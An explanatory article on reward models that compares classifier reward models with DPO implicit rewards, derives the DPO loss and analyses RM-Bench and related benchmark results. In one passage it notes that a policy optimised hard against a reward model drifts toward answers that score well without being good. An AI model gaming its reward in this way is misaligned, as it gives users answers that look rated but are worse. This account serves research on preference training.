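# Yantao Liu's RM-Bench comparison of DPO implicit rewards with classifier reward models

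## How a classifier and a DPO model each score an answer

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to track how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in post-training, the stage in which a language model that can already predict text learns to behave as a useful assistant. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or truthful answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. Developers train a reward model on many such judgments so that it can score answers no person has looked at.

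The usual design is the classifier reward model, a language model with an added output layer that produces the score directly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023, instead trains a language model on human judgments without building a reward model. A DPO-trained model can still score answers using its implicit reward, a number calculated from the probabilities it assigns. In *RM-Bench* (2024), a test of reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues compared classifiers and DPO models trained on the same data and found that the DPO models did better. Earlier studies had mostly found that classifiers did better, as Razin, Lin and colleagues noted in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025).

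### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Both kinds of scorer learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. More recent datasets often use a strong language model as the judge, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

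A pair records only which answer won. To get from wins to scores, researchers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that a judge picks answer i over answer j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If we write each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, the probability becomes

P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

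Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

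loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3, 0.69 when the two answers tie, and 3.05 when the wrong answer leads by 3. The pairs the model currently ranks wrongly therefore produce the largest corrections.

### The classifier reward model

At each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. A final layer converts that list into probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues removed this layer and trained the model to output a single number instead. In the standard version that Lambert describes, a small linear layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state at the last token of the answer. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts this new layer and the rest of the network together, commonly in a single pass over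 the data, because further passes tend to make the model memorise the training pairs.

The simplest use of the finished reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This does not change the language model. In rejection sampling, developers also train the language model on the highest-scoring answers, often after generating 10 to 30 or more per prompt.

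Reinforcement learning depends more heavily on the scores. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because the score only approximates human judgment, a policy optimized hard enough will drift towards answers that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues countered this by subtracting a penalty from the score that grew as the policy moved away from the model it started from. DPO builds on the same penalty.

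### Deriving the implicit reward

Let x stand for the prompt, y for an answer, π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the reference model, the model from which training started. Reinforcement learning with the penalty looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over answers that the policy generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the same answers, and it equals zero only if the two models give every answer the same probability. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away.

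Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that this problem has an exact solution on paper. Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they combine into one average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of

log(π/π_ref) − r/β = log[ π / (π_ref · e^(r/β)) ]

The expression under π on the right is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that its values need not add up to 1. Dividing by their total fixes this. The total is

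Z(x) = sum over all answers y of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

With that correction, the quantity to minimise is the KL divergence between π and the corrected distribution, minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions coincide. The optimal policy is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In other words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to the reward. Nobody can compute it this way in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer that the model could possibly write, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. But the equation also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

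r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

So the reward can be recovered from the optimal policy, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to one prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What is left, with the policy in training put in place of the optimal one, is the DPO loss:

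loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with true rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 1. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, so the logarithms of their ratios to the reference are 0.38 and −0.62. Both are lower than the true rewards by log Z(x), which is 0.62 here. Subtracting one from the other cancels this term and leaves the true gap of exactly 1.

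DPO was attractive in practice because it made reinforcement learning unnecessary. Xiao and colleagues count four models in memory at once for the classic method and two for DPO. Training with DPO also produces an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), which can score any answer to any prompt. Ranking two answers to the same prompt doesn't require Z(x), for the reason just given. It doesn't require β either, because multiplying both scores by the same positive number cannot change their order. Liu and colleagues leave β out of the formula, which makes no difference to their rankings. β does matter during training. At β = 0.1, the log-ratios of two answers have to differ by 10 to express a reward gap of 1.

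Z(x) no longer cancels when the answers respond to different prompts. Classifier scores have a similar weakness, because their loss also compares answers only within a prompt and so doesn't set a common zero point across prompts.

Any language model, however poor, is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. Substituting β log(π/π_ref) for the reward in the formula for Z(x) gives 1, which confirms this. The formula therefore always gives a score, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that the score tracks quality. Only experiments can show whether it does on pairs outside the training data.

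### What the two scorers share

Razin and colleagues stress that a classifier and a DPO model can start from the same language model and train on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, differing only in how they compute the reward. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the hidden state after the last token. The DPO model adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and subtracts the same sum under the reference model.

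Scoring with the implicit reward takes two language models, so someone who downloads a DPO model without its reference model cannot compute the score properly. A DPO model also writes answers, and raising its reward for an answer means raising the probability that it writes that answer, which is not true of a classifier.

### An example with and without the reference model

The numbers in this example are invented. A DPO-trained model scores two answers to one question, a long correct one and a short wrong one. Log-probabilities are always zero or below, and the closer they are to zero, the more probable the text.

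| | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long answer | −300 | −304 | +4 |
| Wrong, short answer | −42 | −43 | +1 |

Training has made both answers more probable, with a larger increase for the correct one. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.4 for the correct answer and 0.1 for the other, so the correct answer scores higher. Without β, the rewards are 4 and 1, and the ranking is the same.

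When the reference model is unavailable, Liu and colleagues set π_ref to 1 for every answer. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the score is the policy's log-probability, and the wrong answer scores higher, −42 to −300, mainly because it is shorter. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so long answers nearly always have lower log-probabilities than short ones. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes most of this effect, because the reference model also assigns the long answer a low probability. What remains is the change that preference training made.

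The score still depends on length after the subtraction. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a DPO-trained model write several answers to each prompt, used the implicit reward to pick the best and the worst, and ran DPO again on those pairs. The answers with the highest reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than those with the lowest. Deducting a small amount from the reward for each character brought the average difference down to −21. The implicit reward evidently carried useful information too, because with that correction and some of the original preference data mixed back in, the procedure raised the models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, by more than eight points.

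### Accuracy, and what it leaves out

Researchers usually grade a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of answers that it did not see in training. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success.

Accuracy suits a comparison of classifiers with DPO models particularly well because it depends only on how each model ranks the answers to a prompt. Their raw scores cannot sensibly be compared, since a classifier's scores have no natural zero and the size of an implicit reward depends on β. Measuring accuracy also takes little compute because it does not require training a policy.

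Disagreement between labellers limits how high a reward model can score. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs, so no reward model could have come near 100% on their choices. The team's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose judgments they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. RM-Bench avoids much of this noise by using pairs in which one answer is verifiably better.

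Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version made false by changing one word. That pair counts as a full success, just as a lead of 5 would. A longer false version scored 4.66 and would have counted as a failure. The size of the gap matters in reinforcement learning because the algorithm uses the scores themselves, and a lead of 0.01 gives the policy almost no push towards the truth. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, but it picks the top answer from a long list, so a single bad answer with an inflated score can be chosen over a better one.

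Accuracy on test pairs also doesn't measure how well a reward model trains a policy. The policy keeps changing during reinforcement learning and can end up writing answers unlike any in the test pairs, so good accuracy is only indirect evidence that a reward model will train a good policy. Liu and colleagues checked the link for RM-Bench, using reward models trained on four datasets and the policies that PPO produced with them. They found a correlation of 0.55 between benchmark scores and policy performance (p = 0.07), just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They cite a correlation of 0.21 for RewardBench, an older benchmark.

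## What RM-Bench compared and what it found

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong one when the style of the answers varies. Yantao Liu built it with Zijun Yao, Rui Min, Yixin Cao, Lei Hou and Juanzi Li, at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Earlier benchmarks often paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weaker model, so a reward model could do well by recognising how the strong model writes. To prevent this, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write both answers in most of their pairs.

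### Building the test pairs

The prompts cover chat, math, code and safety. For chat, the team took the AlpacaEval questions that depended on facts and had GPT-4o answer them. They then showed GPT-4o 23 examples of how to corrupt a sentence and had it put a factual error into each answer. Human annotators checked both versions, and 183 prompts remained. For math and code, GPT-4o attempted each problem several times. The team kept one attempt that reached the known solution or passed the unit tests, and one that failed. This produced 529 math items and 228 code items.

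The safety domain has 441 prompts. Of these, 157 sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the correct response is to help. The other 284 are harmful, and the correct response is to refuse. The harmful answers came from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rather than from GPT-4o.

Liu and colleagues give 183 chat items in their text but 129 in their table of statistics. Their results fit 183. With three comparisons per prompt, 183 prompts give 549 comparisons and 129 give 387. One model's chat accuracy of 79.96%, for example, is 439 out of 549, and no whole number out of 387 gives that figure. They also list 447 source problems for math but 529 finished items, so some problems presumably appear more than once.

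Each answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o's original answers are long and use Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and lists. The team had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a long plain version, then summarise the plain version to make a concise one. In chat, correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise style and 423 in the Markdown style.

Each prompt has three correct and three incorrect answers, which form a 3×3 grid of nine pairs. Easy accuracy covers the three pairs where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, Normal accuracy the three where the styles match, and Hard accuracy the three where the correct answer is plainer. A scorer that always favoured the more elaborate answer, regardless of content, would get 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. It would average 50%, the same as guessing, and so would a scorer that always favoured the plainer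 answer. Style bias therefore shows up in the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, not in the average.

### The Tulu 2.5 models

For the comparison, Liu and colleagues used existing models from Tulu 2.5, a set of open models that Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) had trained for *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a study of which parts of preference training matter most. The DPO models and the classifiers both started from Tulu 2 13B, a chat model with 13 billion parameters built on Meta's Llama 2. Tulu 2 13B was also the reference model for the implicit reward.

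The comparison covers four preference datasets. HH-RLHF contains human judgments of how helpful and harmless answers are, and StackExchange comes from the question-and-answer websites. Nectar is synthetic, and Chatbot Arena 2023 records volunteers' votes comparing chatbots. Ivison and colleagues cut the first three to 60,908 pairs each, but Chatbot Arena had only 20,465.

For each dataset, the classifier and the DPO model learned from the same pairs but with different training settings. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO for three passes over the data, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and β = 0.01. They trained the classifiers for one pass, with a learning rate that peaked at 1 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times the DPO rate, and fell to 1 × 10⁻⁶. With batches of 512 pairs, the classifiers received about 119 updates on the larger datasets and 40 on Chatbot Arena. They chose the DPO settings after trying several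 values of β and the learning rate, but took the classifier settings from earlier work. Both sets of settings are ordinary practice, but the comparison is between training settings as well as ways of computing a reward, and 40 updates may be too few for a classifier with a new output layer.

### Average accuracy, with and without the reference model

On all four datasets the DPO model scored higher than the classifier, provided that it had its reference model.

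| Training data | DPO with reference | Classifier | DPO without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

The four DPO models beat their corresponding classifiers by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Without the reference model, their accuracy drops by 6.3 to 14.2 points, leaving all four below their classifiers and two doing worse than guessing.

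Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO's advantage comes from the reference model, and they cite the drop in accuracy without it as support. The drop shows that the DPO score needs its reference model, but not why the full score beats a classifier's. The implicit reward is defined as a comparison with the reference model, so leaving the reference out produces a different, cruder score. Accuracy could have dropped just as far if the full score had been worse than the classifier's.

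The cruder score also penalises long answers. *RewardBench* (2024) had pointed this out, and Liu and colleagues built on that benchmark's code, but they mention no correction for the penalty. Some answers to a question in RM-Bench are ten times as long as others, so the penalty could decide many comparisons.

### Most of the gain comes from chat

The average weights the four domains equally. Liu and colleagues published the scores for each domain but not the differences in the next table, which are the DPO model's score minus the classifier's. All later calculations in this section also start from their published scores.

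| Training data | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.5 | −3.2 | +1.5 | −0.8 | +2.0 |
| StackExchange | +7.6 | −1.1 | +2.3 | +3.1 | +3.0 |
| Nectar | +10.2 | +4.6 | +3.1 | +0.7 | +4.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | +13.4 | +1.3 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +5.3 |

Chat accounts for more than half of DPO's lead on every dataset. Without chat, the classifier would lead by 0.8 points on HH-RLHF, and DPO's lead on the other three datasets would shrink to between 1.4 and 2.8 points. Chat holds 13% of the prompts but counts for 25% of the average. If every prompt were weighted equally, DPO would still lead on all four datasets, by 0.7, 3.6, 2.7 and 2.5 points in the order of the table.

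In math and code, neither method does much better than guessing. The eight models score between 47.8% and 54.3% in math and between 49.5% and 54.2% in code. Because they mostly cannot tell correct responses from incorrect ones in these domains, differences of a few points between them are weak evidence about which method is better.

The safety averages hide large differences in opposite directions on harmful and harmless prompts. With StackExchange data, the DPO model beats the classifier by 21 points on harmful prompts, where the refusal is the right choice, and trails it by 15 on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer is. With Chatbot Arena data, the DPO model is 12 points behind on harmful prompts and 24 ahead on harmless ones. The other two datasets show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. This suggests the two methods differ mainly in how strongly they favour refusals in general,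 and less in how well they recognise when a refusal is right.

The DPO model trained on Chatbot Arena scored the refusal higher in only 35% of comparisons on harmful prompts. This fits what Ivison and colleagues found when they tested the answers written by the same kind of model. DPO training on Chatbot Arena lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and they suggested that the Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

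### Style bias changes direction

The results by difficulty don't support a simple claim that DPO models resist style bias better.

| Training data | Easy: DPO | Easy: classifier | Normal: DPO | Normal: classifier | Hard: DPO | Hard: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 53.6 | 69.2 | 63.0 | 61.4 | 69.6 | 49.7 |
| StackExchange | 79.5 | 86.7 | 63.0 | 60.3 | 37.2 | 23.7 |
| Nectar | 86.7 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 55.5 | 25.4 | 45.4 |
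| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 82.8 | 87.0 | 60.2 | 54.2 | 29.5 | 15.5 |

On Hard pairs, DPO leads by 19.9 points with HH-RLHF, 13.5 with StackExchange and 14.0 with Chatbot Arena, but trails by 20.0 with Nectar. With every dataset, the method that does better on Hard does worse on Easy. Much of the gap on Hard therefore reflects a difference in which style each model scores higher.

The clearest case is the HH-RLHF DPO model, which has the highest Hard accuracy of the 36 models in Liu and colleagues' full results (69.6%) but scores only 53.6% on Easy pairs. A model that scored answers only on content would do about the same on both, so this one appears to favour plain answers. In math, it scores 64.7% on Hard, 50.6% on Normal and 38.0% on Easy, as one would expect if it could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones but tended to favour shorter ones.

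If we ignore direction, the gap between Easy and Hard averages about 43 points for both the DPO models and the classifiers. Even this comparison is rough, because opposite biases in different domains can cancel out. The Nectar classifier has a gap of only 16 points overall, but it strongly favours elaborate answers in chat (74.5% on Easy, 15.9% on Hard) and plain ones in math (32.1% on Easy, 63.6% on Hard).

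Normal accuracy is a cleaner measure because the two answers share a style, and here DPO leads on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 8.8 points. In chat its lead is larger:

| Training data | Chat, Normal: DPO | Chat, Normal: classifier |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 71.0 | 59.7 |
| StackExchange | 73.4 | 67.2 |
| Nectar | 63.6 | 48.1 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 76.1 | 54.3 |

These are the strongest numbers in DPO's favour. Length could explain a little of the advantage, because the long incorrect chat answers average 55 to 66 tokens more than the correct ones in the same style, which would help a scorer that favours short answers. But the Chatbot Arena DPO model strongly favours elaborate answers in chat and still has the highest score in this table. These DPO models seem to have detected factual errors that the classifiers missed.

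### How far the result can be trusted

Liu and colleagues tested one family of models at one size, with a single trained model for each method and dataset, and they report no confidence intervals. Training again with a different random seed might change any of the scores, by an amount that can't be estimated from the data. If the two methods were equally good and the four datasets independent, DPO would still score higher on all four one time in sixteen.

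With only 183 chat prompts, the standard error of a model's accuracy could be as large as 3.7 points. That could explain a lead of 6 points, but the 22-point lead on Normal chat pairs is much too large for it to explain. Computing the scores also introduces some error. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an Interconnects newsletter article by the benchmark's maintainers, reports that changing only the number of answers processed at once moved one reward model's accuracy from 76.4% to 77.6%. It concludes that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable for most results of this kind. The average DPO leads on HH-RLHF and StackExchange, 2.0 and 3.0 points, are within that range.

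The Tulu 2.5 classifiers may also be weaker than typical classifier reward models. A 13B classifier from the same series, trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, averaged 47.8% and came last of the 36 models, while the 70B version scored 62.8%. The top thirteen models in the 2024 ranking are reward models that aren't DPO models, and the first is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a purpose-built reward model, with 70.1%. The best DPO model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, is fourteenth with 64.8%. The ranking mixes different base models and training data, so it cannot isolate the effect of the method.

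### Scoring answers and training policies

The correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and policy performance was measured on four Tulu 2.5 classifiers, so it doesn't cover DPO scorers. Its p-value of 0.07 is consistent with twelve data points, one for each classifier on each of three kinds of task, and these points are not fully independent. Liu and colleagues warn that the correlation may not hold for other base models or training algorithms.

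Ivison and colleagues had already trained policies on the same data, one directly with DPO and another with PPO and a classifier, and compared them on 11 benchmarks. The PPO policy had the higher average score when trained on UltraFeedback or on any of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues later used. Its mean lead was 0.7 points, ranging from 0.1 with HH-RLHF to 1.2 with Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback. PPO did better in reasoning, coding and safety, and worse in truthfulness.

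So classifiers that scored lower than DPO models on RM-Bench had helped produce slightly better policies than DPO did. The two results are compatible because Ivison and colleagues tested the answers that DPO models generate, whereas RM-Bench tests how well the models score answers mostly written by GPT-4o. PPO also has an advantage unrelated to its reward model, because the policy learns from new answers it generates during training. A direct test would run PPO twice, once with the classifier and once with the implicit reward, but neither team did that.

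Even a real lead of a few points in accuracy might not matter much for training. When Ivison and colleagues trained their 13B classifier on a larger mixture of data, its RewardBench score rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the resulting PPO policy fell from 62.2 to 61.6. The better classifier did raise the average from 56.9 to 58.3 when it picked the best of 16 answers. An accurate reward model may therefore be more useful for choosing among finished answers than for reinforcement learning.

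### The claim and its follow-up

Liu and colleagues write cautiously in their introduction that DPO models "demonstrate more potential in reward modeling". Their conclusion makes the stronger claim that DPO models "outperform sequence-classification reward models", without limiting this to the Tulu pairs. The introduction's wording fits the evidence better. The abstract doesn't mention DPO, and it was unchanged when the paper appeared as an oral at ICLR 2025.

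The team later added results for DeepSeek-R1 to the RM-Bench project page and invited other researchers to test other reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 reads both answers and writes out its thinking before choosing one. It scored 85.3% overall and 93.6% in math, so the near-chance math results of the Tulu models reflect the limits of those models as scorers rather than a flaw in the questions. The page lists no further comparison of DPO models with classifiers.

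## Results from other benchmarks and matched training runs

Several other tests have compared classifiers with DPO models, and classifiers did better in most of them. Some tests used already released models, which differ in much more than how they compute a reward. Others, including the Tulu 2.5 team's, trained both kinds of model on the same data, so they test RM-Bench's finding more directly.

### Released models on RewardBench

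*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench and used it to score more than 80 reward models. The Chat part pairs good answers with clearly worse ones, and Chat Hard contains trick questions and subtler differences. The Safety part tests refusals, and Reasoning pairs correct code and math with flawed versions. A fifth part, which counts half as much as each of the others, reuses test sets from four older preference datasets, including Anthropic's data on helpfulness and OpenAI's on summaries.

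The 20 highest-ranked open models included eight classifiers and nine DPO models. This table gives their average accuracy, calculated from the published scores, with the range in brackets.

| Part of RewardBench | Classifiers | DPO models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 (96.9–99.4) | 92.8 (81.6–97.5) |
| Chat Hard | 62.2 (50.7–76.8) | 60.7 (55.5–68.6) |
| Safety | 87.4 (81.2–92.2) | 76.9 (65.8–85.5) |
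| Reasoning | 84.8 (73.9–97.3) | 78.0 (72.5–89.4) |
| Older test sets | 74.0 (71.4–75.3) | 52.3 (48.4–55.7) |

The DPO models did little better than guessing on the older test sets. The final version of *RewardBench*, published in 2025, kept the conclusion that DPO models generalise poorly to these sets and vary more in performance. Some high-scoring classifiers, such as UltraRM-13b, had an advantage because they were trained on other parts of the same datasets. Starling-RM-34B scored 71.4%, although the Starling classifiers had no such training.

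The models in this table also have different base models and training data, which can matter as much as the method. Two versions of the Zephyr DPO model differ only in how their developers filtered the training pairs, and they score 74.3% and 61.0% on Safety. That difference is larger than any gap between the two columns except the one on the older test sets.

One subset of Chat Hard resembles the RM-Bench pairs in which both answers have the same style. Each of its 134 pairs contains two similarly written answers, one of which responds to a slightly different question. Lambert and colleagues give detailed scores for nine models they chose as examples. Three of the four DPO models scored between 71.6% and 83.6% on this subset, while the best of the five classifiers scored 67.9% and three of them scored below 40%. The classifiers did better on a small set of 37 pairs that differ in general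 quality. The sample is small, but the results fit those of RM-Bench, where DPO's lead was clearest on chat answers that shared a style and differed in a fact.

Lambert and colleagues also scored 14 DPO models without their reference models. Average accuracy fell by 4.5 to 18.0 points, much as it did on RM-Bench. The losses came mainly from Chat Hard and Safety, while Reasoning scores rose for 11 of the 14 models. Many code pairs differ by only one or two tokens, so the penalty on long answers would have little effect there.

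Chat accuracy rose by 25 to 36 points for three Qwen models when they were scored without the reference model. This could be because the wrong reference model had been chosen, as Qwen's developers hadn't documented which one they used. Lambert and colleagues found that a similar but incorrect reference model reduced a DPO scorer's accuracy to about chance. Tests of released DPO models may therefore understate how accurate the implicit reward can be. The RM-Bench comparison avoided this problem because the reference model for Tulu 2.5 was known.

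### Requested styles in RMGAP

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models' scores reflect the kind of answer a user wants. Each of the 1,097 items has four answers to one question, written in different styles, and four prompts, each of which makes a different answer the best choice. In one item, a prompt asks for a precise definition of armed robbery for legal documents, and another asks for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrased versions.

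Pairwise accuracy is how often the requested answer outscores each of the other three, compared one at a time, and guessing gives 50%. Tulu 3 8B's classifier scored 62.68% and its DPO model 55.38%. Best-of-four accuracy is how often the requested answer outscores all three others, and guessing gives 25%. The classifier scored 39.26% and the DPO model 31.07%. On both measures, the classifier was more than twice as far above chance as the DPO model.

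The test has 13,164 prompts, so sampling error is unlikely to explain these gaps. Differences in training data might, because Zhou and Li describe the two Tulu models as sharing a backbone, but the models may have learned from different preference pairs. Classifiers also don't always beat DPO models on this test. RM-Mistral-7B, a classifier from RewardBench's top 20, scored 50.01%, below both DPO models that Zhou and Li tested, although a score so close to chance could also come from a fault in running the model.

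RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can recognize the correct answer when style is a distraction, while RMGAP tests whether it can recognize the style the user asked for. The RMGAP team checked the math and code answers so that correctness would not decide the comparison. A classifier could therefore be better at matching style to a request and still miss a factual error that a DPO model catches.

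### Training both scorers on the same pairs

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers and DPO models on identical preference pairs. They started from three chat models, trained with three random seeds, and used three datasets: Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback (in which GPT-4 chose the better answers). They tested each trained model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

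| Starting model | Training data | Own dataset: DPO | Own dataset: classifier | Other datasets: DPO | Other datasets: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Chatbot Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
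| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On familiar data, the two methods perform about equally well. The classifier won 52% of the experiments, and the average difference across the table is less than 0.1 points. On the other datasets, the classifier scores higher in every row, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. Across all their tests with unfamiliar data, Lin and colleagues found that the DPO models scored an average of 3 points lower than the classifier, and at most 7 points lower.

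The gap averages 3.7 points with Gemma 2B as the starting model, 1.4 with Gemma 7B and 3.2 with Mistral 7B. The one-point gap for Gemma 7B trained on Chatbot Arena is smaller than the variation between random seeds. Lin and colleagues didn't test models as large as the 13B ones in the RM-Bench comparison.

Changing the dataset usually changes both the prompts and the responses. In a prompt shift, the questions differ from those in training, as when developers use a reward model in a new domain. In a response shift, the questions are of the same kind but the answers come from a different source, as when a policy changes during training.

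Lin and colleagues tested prompt shift and response shift separately in further experiments with Gemma 2B. For the prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, using choices by the same labellers. For the response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 judged. The classifier did better than the DPO implicit reward in both cases.

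When Lin and colleagues broke down Gemma 2B's results by test set, the DPO model still won 4 of the 15 comparisons on unfamiliar data, each by 1.3 points or less. It also did better on RewardBench after training on Chatbot Arena, with 60.1% against 56.3%, but lost by 6.9 points after HH-RLHF and 5.7 after UltraFeedback. Chatbot Arena also gave DPO its largest lead on RM-Bench. However, Lin and colleagues may have scored the DPO models on only part of RewardBench, because the scores correspond to whole numbers out of 96, 128, 192 and 368 pairs, far fewer than the benchmark contains.

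*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a more extreme matched experiment. A DPO model and a classifier both started from the same Pythia 1.4B model and trained on preference pairs with randomised labels. The DPO model memorised the labels almost perfectly, and its loss on correctly labelled test pairs rose. The classifier's loss stayed near the level of guessing, so DPO can fit noise that a classifier doesn't fit, at least in a small model. Real preference data also contains a signal to learn, so the result doesn't show how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

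### Why the matched results may disagree

Distribution shift alone can't explain why Lin and colleagues' classifiers outperformed DPO implicit rewards while the Tulu 2.5 classifiers did worse than them. RM-Bench also involves shifts in both prompts and answers, because its prompts and its mostly GPT-4o-written answers come from outside the Tulu models' training data. The two comparisons also share two training datasets, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

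Training settings are one possible cause. Lin and colleagues searched for good settings for both methods, whereas the Tulu 2.5 team took its classifier settings from earlier work. The learning rate probably isn't the cause. In a search with Gemma 7B on UltraFeedback, the Tulu team's rate gave 80.8% accuracy, only 0.6 points below the best. The Tulu classifiers may still have been weak because they were trained for a small number of updates.

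The tests also define a right answer differently. Lin and colleagues' test labels record which answer a person or GPT-4 preferred, and such preferences often favour certain lengths and formats. A scorer that learns to favour them too gains accuracy on their tests but, on average, not on RM-Bench. With three of the four RM-Bench datasets, the classifier favoured elaborate answers more than the DPO model did. Classifiers might therefore be better at predicting preferences in general, and DPO models better at detecting certain factual errors. Testing this explanation would require scoring the same pair of models on both kinds of test, which neither comparison does.

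### Using the scores for further training

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the difference matters when a reward model is used to create new training data. They used iterative DPO, in which a policy trains on its own best- and worst-scoring answers, as in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. The policy, Gemma 2B, wrote eight answers per prompt, and both reward models had been trained on UltraFeedback.

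They measured the result by win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, with a correction for answer length.

| Source of the scores | Before preference training | After first DPO training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

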